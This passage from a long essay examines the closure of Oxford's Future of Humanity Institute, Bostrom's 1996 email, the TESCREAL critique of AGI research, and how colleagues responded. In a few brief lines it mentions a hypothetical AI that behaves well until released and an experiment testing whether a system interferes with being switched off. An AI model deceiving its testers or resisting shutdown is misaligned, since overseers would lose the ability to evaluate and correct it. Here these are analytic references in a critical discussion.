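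Flynn concluded that "FHI died because Oxford killed it". He and Ó hÉigeartaigh both describe a relationship that had broken down long before the end, and they disagree mainly about who was to blame. Bostrom's neglect helps to explain why FHI had so little support in the faculty when it needed it, but not why the faculty kept a freeze in place for more than three years when it could have set conditions for lifting it or openly ended the arrangement in 2020. Nobody on either side has described the faculty offering such conditions.

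### The Global Priorities Institute

Comparing FHI with the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), another institute in the same faculty, helps somewhat to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of FHI's behaviour. GPI was founded in 2018 and brought together philosophers, economists and psychologists to study how to do the most good. It had close ties to effective altruism, worked on many of the same questions as FHI, and shared a building with FHI from 2021.

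GPI could still recruit while FHI was under its freeze, and advertised a senior post in *Senior Research Fellow in Philosophy 2021*. Something about FHI had therefore led the faculty to treat it differently. The freeze was not a general response to the pandemic, and the faculty's ordinary rules did not make it impossible to run an institute concerned with the long-term future.

Management is one obvious possible explanation, but the two institutes also produced different work. Ough calls GPI less zany than FHI and "more academically legible". GPI's researchers published regularly in leading philosophy journals such as *Ethics* and *Noûs*, and its economics trainees went on to universities such as Chicago, Stanford and MIT. By the standards Bowerman attributed to the faculty, these were valuable results. FHI deliberately gave less weight to credentials and mainstream acceptance. GPI's easier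 relations could therefore reflect better manners, more conventional research or a smaller burden on the administrators, and comparing only two institutes is not enough to separate these explanations.

In 2024, and again in his 2025 book, Ough cited GPI as an organisation that had survived the faculty's bureaucracy. But GPI closed at the end of July 2025, after seven years, without giving a reason on its website.

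GPI's closure makes the comparison with FHI less useful than it looked in 2024. The comparison still shows that the faculty treated FHI unusually harshly in 2021, but no longer that a more cooperative FHI would have been secure at Oxford. GPI's closure also shows that an institute of this kind could close there without its director having written a racist email, although the two institutes may have closed for unrelated reasons.

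### The collapse of FTX

FTX made Sam Bankman-Fried, a supporter of effective altruism, one of the world's youngest billionaires. In the summer of 2022 he was planning to give large sums to longtermist projects. Ough writes that every other person in FHI's building seemed to be travelling between Oxford and the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was based. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, remembered the mood as "pretty buoyant". Then FTX failed, and it emerged that Bankman-Fried had swindled his customers.

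The loss of his money cannot have done much direct harm to FHI inside Oxford, since the institute already had funds it could not spend and the faculty had forbidden it to raise more. It may have mattered more to FHI's chances of leaving the university, which senior staff considered and the governance team had already done. A very rich donor would have made leaving easier, but Ough reports that senior staff were reluctant because they valued the connection with Oxford, and he does not mention money as the obstacle.

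Damage to FHI's reputation is harder to assess. The Center for Genetics and Society's *End of the Future of Humanity* suggested that Bankman-Fried's disgrace might have affected the university's attitude. The centre, which has criticised Bostrom since at least 2006, offered no evidence, and Ough only imagines how the philosophers must have felt. The suggestion is reasonable, because FHI shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism and anyone at Oxford could see the connection. However, GPI had equally close links to effective altruism and stayed open for more than two and a half years after FTX failed. If the scandal alone could make Oxford close an institute, GPI should have been in similar danger.

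The collapse also happened about two years after the freeze, so it could only have made an existing problem worse. Because Bostrom published the email within a few months of the collapse, nobody could easily tell which scandal did more to lower FHI's standing in 2023.

### The email and the suspension

The email did not start FHI's decline, since the faculty had imposed the freeze more than two years before Bostrom's apology. A commenter in *FHI has shut down yesterday* had taken part in a review, before the controversy began, of FHI's position within Oxford and the options for its future. This person wrote that relations were by then "already highly dysfunctional", and that the email could not have helped FHI to win allies.

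Torres called the email the last straw, which is a more careful claim because it allows for earlier problems, so the 2020 freeze does not count against it. Testing the claim requires knowing what the email changed in 2023, and whether the faculty would otherwise have renewed the contracts it let expire at the end of that year.

The clearest change was Bostrom's suspension, which kept him out of FHI's affairs for perhaps seven months while the university refused to discuss the institute's future with anyone else there. Ough reports that senior staff spent FHI's difficult last years looking for a way to save it. They discussed having a chief executive manage the institute while Bostrom stayed in charge of research. They also considered joining one of Oxford's colleges and held talks with the Faculty of Physics about a transfer. Bostrom's agreement was essential to the first plan and would have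 mattered to the others. A college or another faculty would also have had to take on an institute whose director was under investigation for racism.

Ough does not date these talks, and if the physics plan had already failed by the end of 2022, the suspension cannot have caused the failure. FHI staff suspected that the Faculty of Philosophy had sabotaged the transfer, but Ough gives no evidence beyond their suspicion. The available evidence shows only that the suspension took away FHI's main negotiator for much of the last year in which a rescue was possible. Given Cotton-Barratt's view of how Bostrom handled the university, losing Bostrom may have hurt FHI less than losing a more diplomatic director would have. But Oxford did not let anyone else negotiate in his place.

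The email may also have influenced the faculty's decision directly. In January 2023, the faculty's board publicly rejected Bostrom's views, including something in the apology itself, and by the end of the year the faculty had decided not to renew the contracts. The email gave members who already wanted to be rid of FHI another reason, and would have made it harder for any others to keep defending it. But the faculty made its decision after the investigation had ended in Bostrom's favour, and the existing quarrel is enough to explain the decision. No public document records the members' discussions.

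At the pub gathering that FHI's staff held in place of a funeral, Ord said its death had been "overdetermined", meaning it had more than one sufficient cause. He was probably right about the closure itself. In Ough's account, Hammond already felt that the institute was "dying a slow death" before the email became public, and Bostrom had expected the faculty to let it "bleed out" without formally closing it. If the email had stayed in the archive, FHI would most likely still have shrunk to a handful of people and then closed or left Oxford. It might have lasted a year or two longer, and it would have had a director free to argue for it.

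## Critics who linked the email to the case for AI risk

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru asked whether Bostrom's ideas were right, which the people involved in the quarrel over FHI's contracts, money and management rarely did. Gebru studies bias in algorithms and founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). She and Torres hold that the 1996 email reflects a way of thinking about intelligence and human worth that also underlies the pursuit of advanced AI and the warnings about it. If they are right, the email might count against the argument of *Superintelligence* as well as against Bostrom himself.

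Torres made the case in a series of articles for Truthdig that began in January 2023. Gebru and Torres then made it together in a paper in the journal First Monday in April 2024, the month FHI closed. Their subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle roughly the full range of human mental tasks. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's web page introducing the paper, states the central claim that the values behind much of the effort to build AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition.

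TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect machines to improve themselves until they far surpass humans, cosmists hope to spread through space and re-engineer the universe, and Rationalists try to train themselves to reason better. In Truthdig's public discussion *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres said the acronym began as a convenience, because the two had been writing about Bostrom, who had ties to nearly all of these movements, and could not keep listing them all for him and everyone else.

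### How the critics use the email

Torres wrote in Truthdig that one statement should not define a person's whole career, and that someone can say a racist thing without being a racist, or can change. Torres treated the email as background to "everything Bostrom's written since then", and so as a reason to read a later passage as being about race when it might or might not be. This is a fair way to use evidence about an author, provided that the passage really is ambiguous and readers can see all of it.

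Gebru made a broader claim in a social media post, writing that Bostrom's "entire career" had consisted of raising awareness about "dysgenic pressures", the worry about falling intelligence that he discussed in his 2002 paper. In May 2023, she also objected to Yoshua Bengio citing Bostrom (People of Color in Tech, 2023).

Others used the email to criticize transhumanism in general. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Transhumanism is Eugenics for Educated White Liberals* (2023), which appeared a week after Vice's report, objected that Vice had called the Extropians list a gathering place for transhumanists without explaining how their ideas connect with white supremacy and prejudice against disabled people.

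The First Monday paper probably uses the email too, but only as a small part of its case. Globaia's section-by-section notes on the paper mention messages from 1996 in which leading figures on the Extropians list ranked races by intelligence, and cite a 2023 work by Torres as the source. That description fits Bostrom's email, and it belongs to a part of the paper that also covers remarks by several other people. Gebru and Torres would have nearly the same case without the email. Jaiswal's summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), covers the whole argument without mentioning it.

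### The passage on "dysgenic pressures"

Critics most often link the email to a short section of an early paper, *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002). The paper covers possible disasters under 23 headings, including four catch-alls for unforeseen ones. Bostrom listed "dysgenic" pressures (the quotation marks are his) among the "crunches". In a crunch, human life continues but humanity never develops into "posthumanity", the much more capable form of life that transhumanists hope for.

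Torres quotes the sentences in which Bostrom says that people with greater intellectual achievements seemed to be having fewer children in some places, and that over a long time this might leave us with "a less brainy but more fertile species". The quotation in Truthdig stops there. Bostrom went on for three more short paragraphs:

- IQ scores had in fact risen dramatically over the past century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Researchers had not settled whether it reflected real gains in important abilities.
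- Genetic engineering would soon let parents choose genes that correlate with intellectual capacity, health and long life.
- Natural genetic change is so slow that other developments would make the issue "moot" before it had any significant effect.

He closed the discussion of crunches by saying that they seemed much less likely than sudden extinction and should not dominate anyone's thinking.

Without this context, a reader of Truthdig would suppose that Bostrom seriously feared the wrong people were having children, when he had raised the possibility and set it aside within a page. Gebru's remark about his entire career is wrong, since the same paper covers nuclear war, engineered viruses, asteroids and badly programmed superintelligence, and gives most of these more space. He did return to the subject in his 2017 chapter with Sandberg, which repeats the point about fertility.

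The missing paragraphs also give the critics some support. One of Bostrom's answers to falling intelligence was that parents could select or engineer their children's genes, and he did not ask there who could afford this or who would decide which traits were desirable. Torres and others call this kind of thinking liberal eugenics, because parents make the choices instead of the state. The full passage is weak evidence that Bostrom was alarmed about who was reproducing. It better supports the view that he found the prospect of genetically improving intelligence unremarkable.

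The email makes it more likely that Bostrom had race in mind when he wrote about genetic decline, since he had linked race to average IQ six years earlier. But whatever he was thinking of, he concluded that the decline would not matter because he expected technology to overtake it. It is hard to see how such a decline could have led him to worry about AI.

### Descent from eugenics

The argument that gives the First Monday paper its subtitle concerns ancestry. It has four premises.

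1. Eugenicists developed transhumanism. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.
2. Transhumanism is itself a form of eugenics. "First-wave" eugenicists tried to control who had children, so any change would take generations. "Second-wave" eugenicists hope to use genetic engineering and other new technologies to improve people within a single generation.
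3. Many of the people who made AGI a goal, or who paid for the work, were transhumanists or belonged to movements that grew out of transhumanism.
4. Those movements kept the discriminatory attitudes of the first wave, including a preoccupation with IQ.

Gebru and Torres conclude that the race to build AGI continues the eugenics tradition. They urge researchers to build well-defined systems for particular purposes instead.

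The history in the first premise is sound, although Torres adds that Huxley came to think eugenicists should reject racism after seeing Nazi Germany. The second premise depends on how much weight one gives the difference between a state sterilising people and parents choosing an embryo. Torres thinks this difference would shrink in practice, because a society full of enhanced people would eventually restrict everyone's freedom.

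Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI and worked on the first book about it, is the best example for the third premise. He was a cosmist who wanted to create "transhuman AGI", and Gebru said that reading him persuaded her that the link to eugenics was direct, not just a matter of undertones. But one founder's motives are weak evidence about the thousands of engineers who came later. Jaiswal reports that Gebru and Torres accept that not everyone who works towards AGI shares these beliefs. They maintain that the beliefs still drive the race, partly because billionaires who hold them have funded so much of it.

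The fourth premise rests mainly on a long catalogue of remarks. Truthdig cites a chapter by Sandberg and another philosopher that took data from *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book notorious for its claims about race and IQ. It also quotes another member of the Extropians list who wanted the "separation of the white and black races". However, in published answers to common questions, written mostly by Bostrom, the World Transhumanist Association condemned both the coercion of the old eugenics and its racist and classist assumptions. Torres thinks the catalogue shows how little that condemnation meant. The catalogue shows that prominent people held or tolerated such views, but not how common the views were, because Torres was looking for examples. Torres also says plainly that some longtermists do not share them.

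It is also unclear whether the seven movements form one tradition. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, describes them as a loosely connected group of beliefs and asks whether the label is informative. Torres admits a large disagreement within the group. Accelerationists think AGI is unlikely to kill everyone and want to build it quickly, while "doomers" expect it to kill everyone. Both want much the same future if AGI goes well.

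The same tradition includes people who are confident that AGI will be safe and people who expect it to end the human race, so the ancestry of *Superintelligence* doesn't show whether its argument is right. Gebru and Torres explain why some people want to build AGI, whereas Bostrom's five steps are about what would happen if they succeeded. Even if every AGI researcher had eugenic motives, those motives would not make a superintelligent machine impossible, give it humane goals or stop it from seeking resources. Anyone who accepted both arguments would have two reasons not to build such a machine.

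Gebru and Torres also object to AGI on grounds that do not depend on history. Engineers normally test a product against its intended use. They argue that a system meant to do anything has no defined use, so nobody can design adequate tests for it, which makes it unsafe. Bostrom also distrusted testing, but because a clever machine might behave well until people released it. Gebru and Torres disagree with him most about the remedy. They would give up on general systems, while Bostrom looked for ways to control a superintelligence because he also expected great benefits from one.

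These critics add that talk of extinction is useful to AI companies, which can present themselves as protecting humanity while selling unsafe products and avoiding responsibility for the harm those products do now. This may be a fair description of the companies, but a company can exploit a warning whether or not the warning is true.

### Intelligence and IQ

The critics' second argument starts from the history of mental testing. Eugenicists helped to develop IQ tests and used them to decide who was fit to have children. Torres argues that intelligence is too complex to reduce to a single number, and that longtermists are nonetheless obsessed with that number. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, argues that the TESCREAL movements rely on the eugenicists' conception of intelligence, and that most of their members dream of a machine with more of it than any human. On this view, the idea of superintelligence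 takes a discredited scale for ranking people and extends it upwards.

One piece of evidence for the obsession is a scheme the Centre for Effective Altruism tested for scoring people by their expected long-term value. According to Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist whom Gebru and Torres cite, a candidate with an IQ of 100 would have lost points, and only an IQ above 120 could earn them. The scheme also gave low scores to people who worked on poverty or climate change and the highest to those who worked on AI.

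Torres also objects to IQ itself, pointing out that Richard Feynman won a Nobel Prize in physics with a reported score of 126, which is good but not exceptional. This suggests that a single number is a poor guide to what one person can achieve. Torres also cites a test that Robert Williams devised in 1972, on which Black people scored considerably higher than white people. That result suggests that scores depend heavily on what test-takers have had the chance to learn. Both are good objections to the sentence Bostrom wrote in 1996.

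Criticisms of IQ have much less bearing on machines, because Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not depend on IQ. A machine that beat every human at chemistry, programming, persuasion and military strategy would satisfy this definition, and be just as dangerous, even if the four abilities had nothing in common and no single number could sum them up. Someone could reject IQ entirely and still accept the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses.

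The argument for a rapid takeoff is more vulnerable to the critics' doubts about IQ. Bostrom's formula for the growth of intelligence treats intelligence as one quantity. By 2015 Hanson had already objected that it is really many separate skills, for reasons unrelated to eugenics or Bostrom's character. The doubts about IQ give his objection some support, but the email is not evidence for it.

On the separate question of how much AGI research took from psychologists, Serpico and Frixione (2018), in *Can the g Factor Play a Role in AGI Research*, discuss the g factor, which psychologists of mental testing define as a general ability used in all kinds of task. They stress that scholars disagree widely about whether it exists, and note that Goertzel and another AGI researcher, Pei Wang, quickly dismissed any connection between it and their work. This complicates the critics' argument, because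 Goertzel is their best example of a direct link from eugenics to AGI.

However, AI research does overlap with psychometrics, the science of mental measurement. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and sets out a way to quantify progress towards it. One of the institutions behind the paper is the Institute for Applied Psychometrics. Researchers who measure machines against human test-takers need to ask what the tests leave out and whom they favour. The critics' worry applies more directly to such measurement than to anything in Bostrom's five steps.

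### Which harms count

The critics also argue that Bostrom's values distort his view of which harms are serious. In outline:

1. Bostrom judges disasters largely by what they do to humanity's long-run potential.
2. The future could contain so many people that a small change in their chances of existing outweighs almost any harm to people alive today.
3. Racism and other injustices to particular groups usually leave that long-run potential intact.
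4. His framework therefore treats them as minor, and the field of AI safety, which grew up around the framework, neglects them.

The second premise depends on very large numbers. Truthdig's *Longtermism and Eugenics* recounts Bostrom's estimate that 10³⁸ people per century could live in our local supercluster of galaxies if our descendants ran simulated worlds on planet-sized computers. He later put the number of possible simulated people in the whole universe at 10⁵⁸. With that second figure, a project that lowered the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰, far too little for anyone to detect, would have an expected gain of 10³⁸ lives. Fewer than 10¹⁰ people are alive now, so by this calculation the project would be worth more than saving all of them.

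Bostrom's papers contain evidence for the charge. In a 2002 paper, he called the genocide of a single people a "local" risk. He listed the world wars, smallpox and AIDS among past disasters and said the worst of them are "mere ripples" from the perspective of humanity as a whole. In a later paper, which Gebru and Torres quote, he wrote that a "giant massacre for man" could be a "small misstep for mankind".

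Defenders reply that Torres quotes such lines selectively. Avital Balwit, who worked at FHI, argued this in *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism*, before the email became public. She cited a passage where Bostrom distinguishes an existential catastrophe from a "mere" collapse of civilisation, then immediately suggests that we might view both as "unimaginably bad outcomes". She gave another example from the longtermist philosopher Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis. In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres reproduced her whole text with corrections between the lines, said she had got almost everything wrong, and noted that she was defending her boss.

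The 2002 paper supports Balwit. In the sentence about ripples, Bostrom calls the disasters tragic for the people they affect. He also writes that describing a risk as endurable does not make it acceptable or unimportant, and one of his examples of an endurable disaster is a Nazi-style empire that lasts for a decade. These qualifications show that he did not think such disasters trivial, but they do not change the ranking. A person can sincerely regret a harm and still never spend money on preventing it, because something else always ranks higher. The critics object to that result as well as to the tone.

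Silva looks for the same ranking in AI safety as a whole. The paper quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that once we are all extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". Silva rejects the assumption that racism is a local problem. Drawing on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, Silva argues that Western thinkers have usually had prosperous white men in mind when speaking of humanity, and that the racism that justified slavery and colonialism was itself a catastrophe that reshaped the whole world.

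The paper then tries to measure the neglect. A language model sorted 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, using their titles and abstracts. Safety research grew from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of the total. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. About 11 percent of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of the papers on AI ethics.

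Part of this difference arises because the model had to put each paper in one category. Its instructions placed discrimination under ethics and catastrophic risk under safety, so a paper mainly about racism would have counted as ethics no matter how concerned its authors were with safety. The figures still show that safety researchers hardly ever mention race, even in passing. Silva has firmer evidence in the safety policies of the leading AI companies. Most of these policies require the company to take extra precautions at set thresholds for help with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Only two of those discussed, from NVIDIA and Cohere, cover discriminatory harm.

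Citing Gebru and Torres, Silva traces the neglect to the field's roots in eugenics, without relying on the email. By late 2026, critics could argue against AI safety's priorities using only the field's published papers and policies.

The argument has real force as an objection to those priorities, because money and attention devoted to preventing extinction cannot also go to present injustice. But it does not refute *Superintelligence*. None of the book's five steps depends on the number of future people, and a machine that took the resources people need to live would kill people of every race. The risk can be serious even if we count only people alive today, since a 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives. How serious it is depends on whether the chance is anywhere near 1 percent, which we cannot determine from the email or from Bostrom's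 values.

### When readers have to trust the author

Rejecting Bostrom's conclusions because he once wrote a racist email would be a genetic fallacy, the error of judging a claim true or false only by its origin. Origin does matter when readers rely on an author's judgement instead of checking a premise themselves. If a bigot publishes a mathematical proof, other mathematicians can check each line, and his bigotry makes no difference to the result. But if he says that in his experience the applicants from some group are less able, nobody else can check his experience, and his bigotry is an excellent reason not to take his word for it.

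The same rule applies to his defenders. Balwit's job at FHI was a good reason to be cautious about her general opinion of Bostrom, but it had no bearing on whether Torres had cut a quotation short, which anyone could check.

Bostrom's claims differ a great deal in how far readers have to trust him:

| Claim | What supports it | Need to trust Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality thesis | A definition of intelligence and some examples | Very little |
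| Instrumental convergence | Reasoning about means and ends | Very little |
| Superintelligence may arrive this century | Expert surveys and the advantages of software over brains | Little |
| Takeoff may be rapid | A simple ratio and estimates of difficulty | Some |
| The overall probability of disaster | His own estimate | A great deal |
| Which scenarios deserve attention | His selection and ranking | A great deal |
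| What a good future would be like | His values | A great deal |

A reader can assess the orthogonality thesis just by considering whether great skill at planning could serve a pointless goal. Omohundro argued for instrumental convergence before Bostrom did, and Sharadin could criticise it without knowing anything about Bostrom's character. Experimenters can also test for the behaviour in working AI systems, and the result would not depend on who first thought of the idea. They can give a system a harmless task, let it find out that somebody is about to switch it off, and see whether it interferes.

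People who accepted Bostrom's estimates of probability because he seemed a careful thinker do have some reason to look at them again. In 2002 he wrote that it would be "misguided" to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 percent, and he called this his subjective opinion. The figure covered every kind of existential risk, including nuclear war and nanotechnology. He described the considerations behind it but gave no calculation deriving 25 percent from them. He also ranked the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct by how likely each seemed to him, with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. He offered this order as a basis for discussion.

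Torres and Gebru do not emphasise Bostrom's remark in the email that repugnant statements appealed to him as long as they were logically correct. The remark is relevant here because somebody who enjoys shocking conclusions may accept them on too little evidence, and the extinction of humanity by its own machines is a shocking conclusion. I would not put this more strongly, because he was 23 at the time and published *Superintelligence* eighteen years later, after colleagues had read and criticised drafts. In 2002 he also warned readers about a related weakness, good-story bias, which leads people to overrate the disasters that would make exciting films. The sensible response is to compare his estimates with other people's.

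The argument from ancestry is strongest against Bostrom's idea of a good future. The 2002 paper defines several kinds of existential disaster by reference to posthumanity, so a world in which people lived contentedly for a million years without enhancing themselves would count as a disaster. Bostrom also considered whether an eighty-year delay in reaching posthumanity might count, since almost everyone now alive would miss it, but he left the question unresolved. Readers who don't want to become posthuman can reject all of this and still agree with him about extinction, which nearly everyone would consider a disaster.

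Embryo selection is the part of Bostrom's work most directly related to the email. Truthdig summarises a paper he published in 2014, the same year as the book. Scientists would pick the embryos with the best genetic markers for intelligence, use stem cells to make new embryos from them, and repeat the process ten times. They would not have to wait for children to grow up, because each generation would exist only in the laboratory. The paper put the possible gain at up to 130 IQ points, or about 13 per round.

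That figure is an upper limit, and IQ means little at such extremes. Test designers usually set the standard deviation at 15 points, so a gain of 130 would put an average person almost nine standard deviations above the mean. No test can measure a score like that, because there are no people to calibrate it against. Torres's criticisms of IQ do little damage to the argument about machines, but they are much more effective here.

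The proposal still differs from the claim in the email, because Bostrom compared races in 1996 and embryos in 2014, and Torres's summary of the paper mentions no racial comparison. But both texts treat IQ as a measure of something that matters greatly about a person. Because Bostrom had once been so careless about what the scores showed, he owed his readers particular care about who would choose the traits, who could pay for them, and what would happen to people born without them. In *Superintelligence*, embryo selection bears on AI mainly through the suggestion that smarter people might solve the control problem in time. Readers who find the proposal repugnant can reject it, but doing so removes one possible remedy without reducing the danger from AI.

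## How colleagues and supporters responded

People who shared Bostrom's concern about AI argued over the email for months. They debated his character, his fitness to run an institute, and whether Black people would feel welcome in effective altruism, but hardly any of them disputed what he had written about AI. Even an anonymous author who wanted him replaced as FHI's director credited *Superintelligence* with putting AI risk "squarely onto the agenda".

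### The first week

Sandberg vouched for Bostrom's character in the Twitter thread that linked to the apology. None of the remarks Truthdig quoted from the thread concern AI. Sandberg knew Bostrom far better than the critics did, but he was also a friend whose job depended on the institute.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, by then acting director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had publicly said he was "profoundly disappointed" that Bostrom did not clearly disavow race science. But in the comments on *Nick Bostrom should step down as Director of FHI*, he wrote that he had never seen or heard racist views during his time at FHI, and would have left if he had. He also remembered Bostrom enthusiastically starting efforts to support scholars from under-represented regions such as South America.

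The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports the effective altruism community, was much harsher. On 12 January, Hashim (2023) posted a one-paragraph statement on its behalf, *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email*. CEA condemned Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words" and called them "fundamentally inconsistent with our mission of building an inclusive and welcoming community". The statement does not mention AI, existential risk or any of Bostrom's work.

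The next morning Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, disputed the opening claim of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) that "all people count equally" is a core belief of effective altruism. He pointed out that health economists often give more weight to saving the young, and that artificial minds might count for more or less than human ones. His reply received 177 points. Others in the thread answered that CEA obviously meant that one person's wellbeing matters as much as another's. AI came up in this exchange only as a question about moral status, and nobody discussed whether it was dangerous.

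A member of CEA's leadership later apologised for the wording, explaining that CEA had drafted the paragraph as a quotation for journalists and should not have posted it on the Forum. The writer said the opening sentence was not meant to imply that Bostrom thought Black people mattered less, but was still glad that CEA had made a statement, because members needed to hear that it cared about inclusion.

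A week after CEA's statement, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small research group in FHI's field, published a longer one signed by its directors, Seth Baum and Tony Barrett. GCRI (2023) called Bostrom's donations and his repudiation of the email "commendable gestures", but objected that he had left open a genetic explanation of racial differences without acknowledging the harm this does. Baum and Barrett also noticed that the line about bloodthirsty mosquitoes was gone from his website by 19 January.

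Baum and Barrett thought the matter went beyond one man's opinions because "Bostrom is not just a lone researcher." They argued that a director needs to understand racism because he hires people, builds a team and represents it to others. They asked for FHI's leaders to at least take training, and for the whole field to do more to support researchers from under-represented groups. They did not ask anyone to reconsider his arguments, and still described him as a senior scholar of the subject.

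### Honesty and welcome

Ordinary members of the EA Forum were divided. The ten posts on its *Bostrom apology* page drew more than 700 comments in total. Habiba Banu's *A personal response*, which criticised the apology, scored highest with 231 points. A defence of Bostrom by a member called Cinera was second with 156, and titotal's *Does EA understand how to apologize for things?* was third with 151. The scores show that both criticism and defence had plenty of support, but they don't count how many members took each side, because the Forum subtracts votes against a post and gives established members' votes more weight.

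Cinera, the Black Nigerian member whose opinion of Bostrom had risen slightly after the apology, argued that if Bostrom was an important thinker about humanity's future, it mattered all the more that he said what he believed. Ives Parr made a more combative case in *Criticizing Bostrom Stifles Honest Discussions and Encourages More Attacks*, which ended with a score of minus 2 and no comments. Parr thought that condemning people for old messages would encourage others to look for more and make members afraid to speak frankly even in private.

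Parr also gave one of the few defences that relied on Bostrom's work, arguing that if Bostrom was right about existential risk, attacks on people trying to prevent human extinction could do enormous harm. But this argument takes Bostrom's conclusion for granted and uses it to protect him. Someone who agreed with Bostrom about the danger could just as well want a spokesman who did not put off recruits and funders, so the importance of the cause does not settle whether Parr is right about him.

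The argument about free speech was partly about who would leave. One member with Asperger's worried that punishing tactless remarks would drive out people who have trouble judging what will offend. A Black member replied to Cinera that most of the Black people they had spoken to were deeply hurt. Another member, interested in AI governance, later described changing the subject when someone at a party guessed they were an effective altruist. They were ashamed of what they saw as the movement's growing tolerance of race science, and cited its response to the email as an example.

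Such losses could matter to AI safety even if every argument in *Superintelligence* is sound, because the field needs people to do the work. Nobody appears to have counted the losses, and these few accounts do not show whether the email or the condemnation of it put more people off.

### Separating the arguments from their author

The best case for judging Bostrom's arguments separately from his email comes from David Thorstad, a critic who did so. Thorstad is a philosopher who has written several papers against longtermism and writes a blog about effective altruism. In *Blog update*, Thorstad (2024) lists three posts on the email and the controversy under "Belonging", a series about inclusion in the movement. He discusses Bostrom's views on AI in a different series, based on his own paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

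According to that hypothesis, machines that improve themselves will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Bostrom's argument for a rapid takeoff is a version of it. Thorstad objects that the hypothesis "rests on undersupported growth assumptions". This objection does not depend on the email or Bostrom's character, because Thorstad makes the same objection to David Chalmers, another philosopher who has defended the hypothesis. Thorstad also wrote a paper disputing several mathematical theorems that other researchers had offered to show that many kinds of artificial agent would seek power, and his case there does not depend on Bostrom's character either.

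A few supporters thought the email reflected on the quality of Bostrom's thinking. Banu argued that anyone who discusses race and intelligence without empathy, or without the history of those ideas, has a blind spot and will probably get things badly wrong. She added that people could reasonably be upset to find such a blind spot in someone who writes about morality and the future of humanity.

Banu's point might apply to Bostrom's picture of a good future, but hardly to the instrumental convergence thesis, and she did not say that it did.

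One commenter on the proposal to replace Bostrom went further, writing that his work was potentially over because nobody could apply his thinking to anything if people suspected that his understanding of humanity contained even a hint of racism. This was mostly a prediction about how audiences would react. The commenter also expected Bostrom to lose the directorship and probably his professorship, but Oxford let him return to his duties that August.

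### Replacing the director

The anonymous proposal appeared on 4 March 2023, while Oxford was still investigating. Its author wanted Bostrom to become a senior research fellow at FHI and keep his Oxford chair. The author denied trying to stop him from writing papers and books and added, "I want him to spend more time on that," which suggests that the author still valued his ideas.

The author raised older complaints about Bostrom's management and also treated the apology as evidence of poor judgement. Any colleague or press officer would have questioned the uncensored slur and the digression on eugenics, so Bostrom had apparently shown the text to nobody. A person who had worked at FHI for two years agreed that this was "pretty disqualifying" in someone so prominent, but accepted that Bostrom had made important contributions to research.

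The author then described the damage to FHI's relationships:

- Jonas Sandbrink, its last full-time biosecurity researcher, had resigned, citing the director's "upsetting behaviour and careless attitude" towards social justice and basic decency.
- Dustin Moskovitz, one of the main funders behind Open Philanthropy, had written on Twitter that people who make dangerous claims without extraordinary evidence "lose credibility and trust swiftly".
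- Peter Wildeford, who helped to run another research organisation in the field, had criticised the apology in a personal post.

Each of them objected to conduct, and none of the remarks quoted in the proposal suggests that Bostrom was wrong about AI. The author also guessed that Open Philanthropy must have raised the problem with FHI, but gave no evidence.

Habryka replied that nobody could separate the institute's ideas from its director so neatly. He called Bostrom "the primary reason why FHI is a successful and truth-oriented research organization". He thought FHI was valuable because its researchers followed ideas that sounded crazy or broke taboos, and that a director chosen for good public relations would end that. He would rather have seen FHI close than have such a director. If Bostrom had stolen money, falsified data or shared dangerous AI research irresponsibly, Habryka would have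 wanted him out, but he did not think that public anger was a good measure of wrongdoing.

Another member pointed out that Habryka's evidence was old. Of the five early researchers Habryka had named, only Sandberg was still at FHI, and the paper he had singled out was ten years old. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought FHI could not have started under anyone but Bostrom, but he was unsure whether it still needed Bostrom in charge. He suggested a second director with real authority over how the institute was run.

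That suggestion addresses most of Habryka's fears, because Bostrom would have kept control of the research. Habryka makes a strong case that FHI needed Bostrom in its first decade, but a much weaker one that it needed him as sole director in 2023. The ideas about AI depended on him even less by then, since *The Precipice* had been out for three years and FHI's governance researchers had moved to another organisation. Before the email came to light, one defender of longtermism had conceded that many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom were fair, but argued that they did not apply to Ord's version of longtermism.

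### Whom the movement trusts

Some effective altruists thought the problem went beyond Bostrom. They pride themselves on good judgement, yet they had looked up to a man who published that apology, and only months earlier many of them had trusted Bankman-Fried. One commenter thought the movement too often put its best researchers in charge of organisations, although people who are good at generating ideas are seldom the best managers. Thorstad also saw a problem with the community's standards of evidence. In 2024 he began a series on "human biodiversity", which he calls the latest form of race science, and its influence on effective altruism and neighbouring communities.

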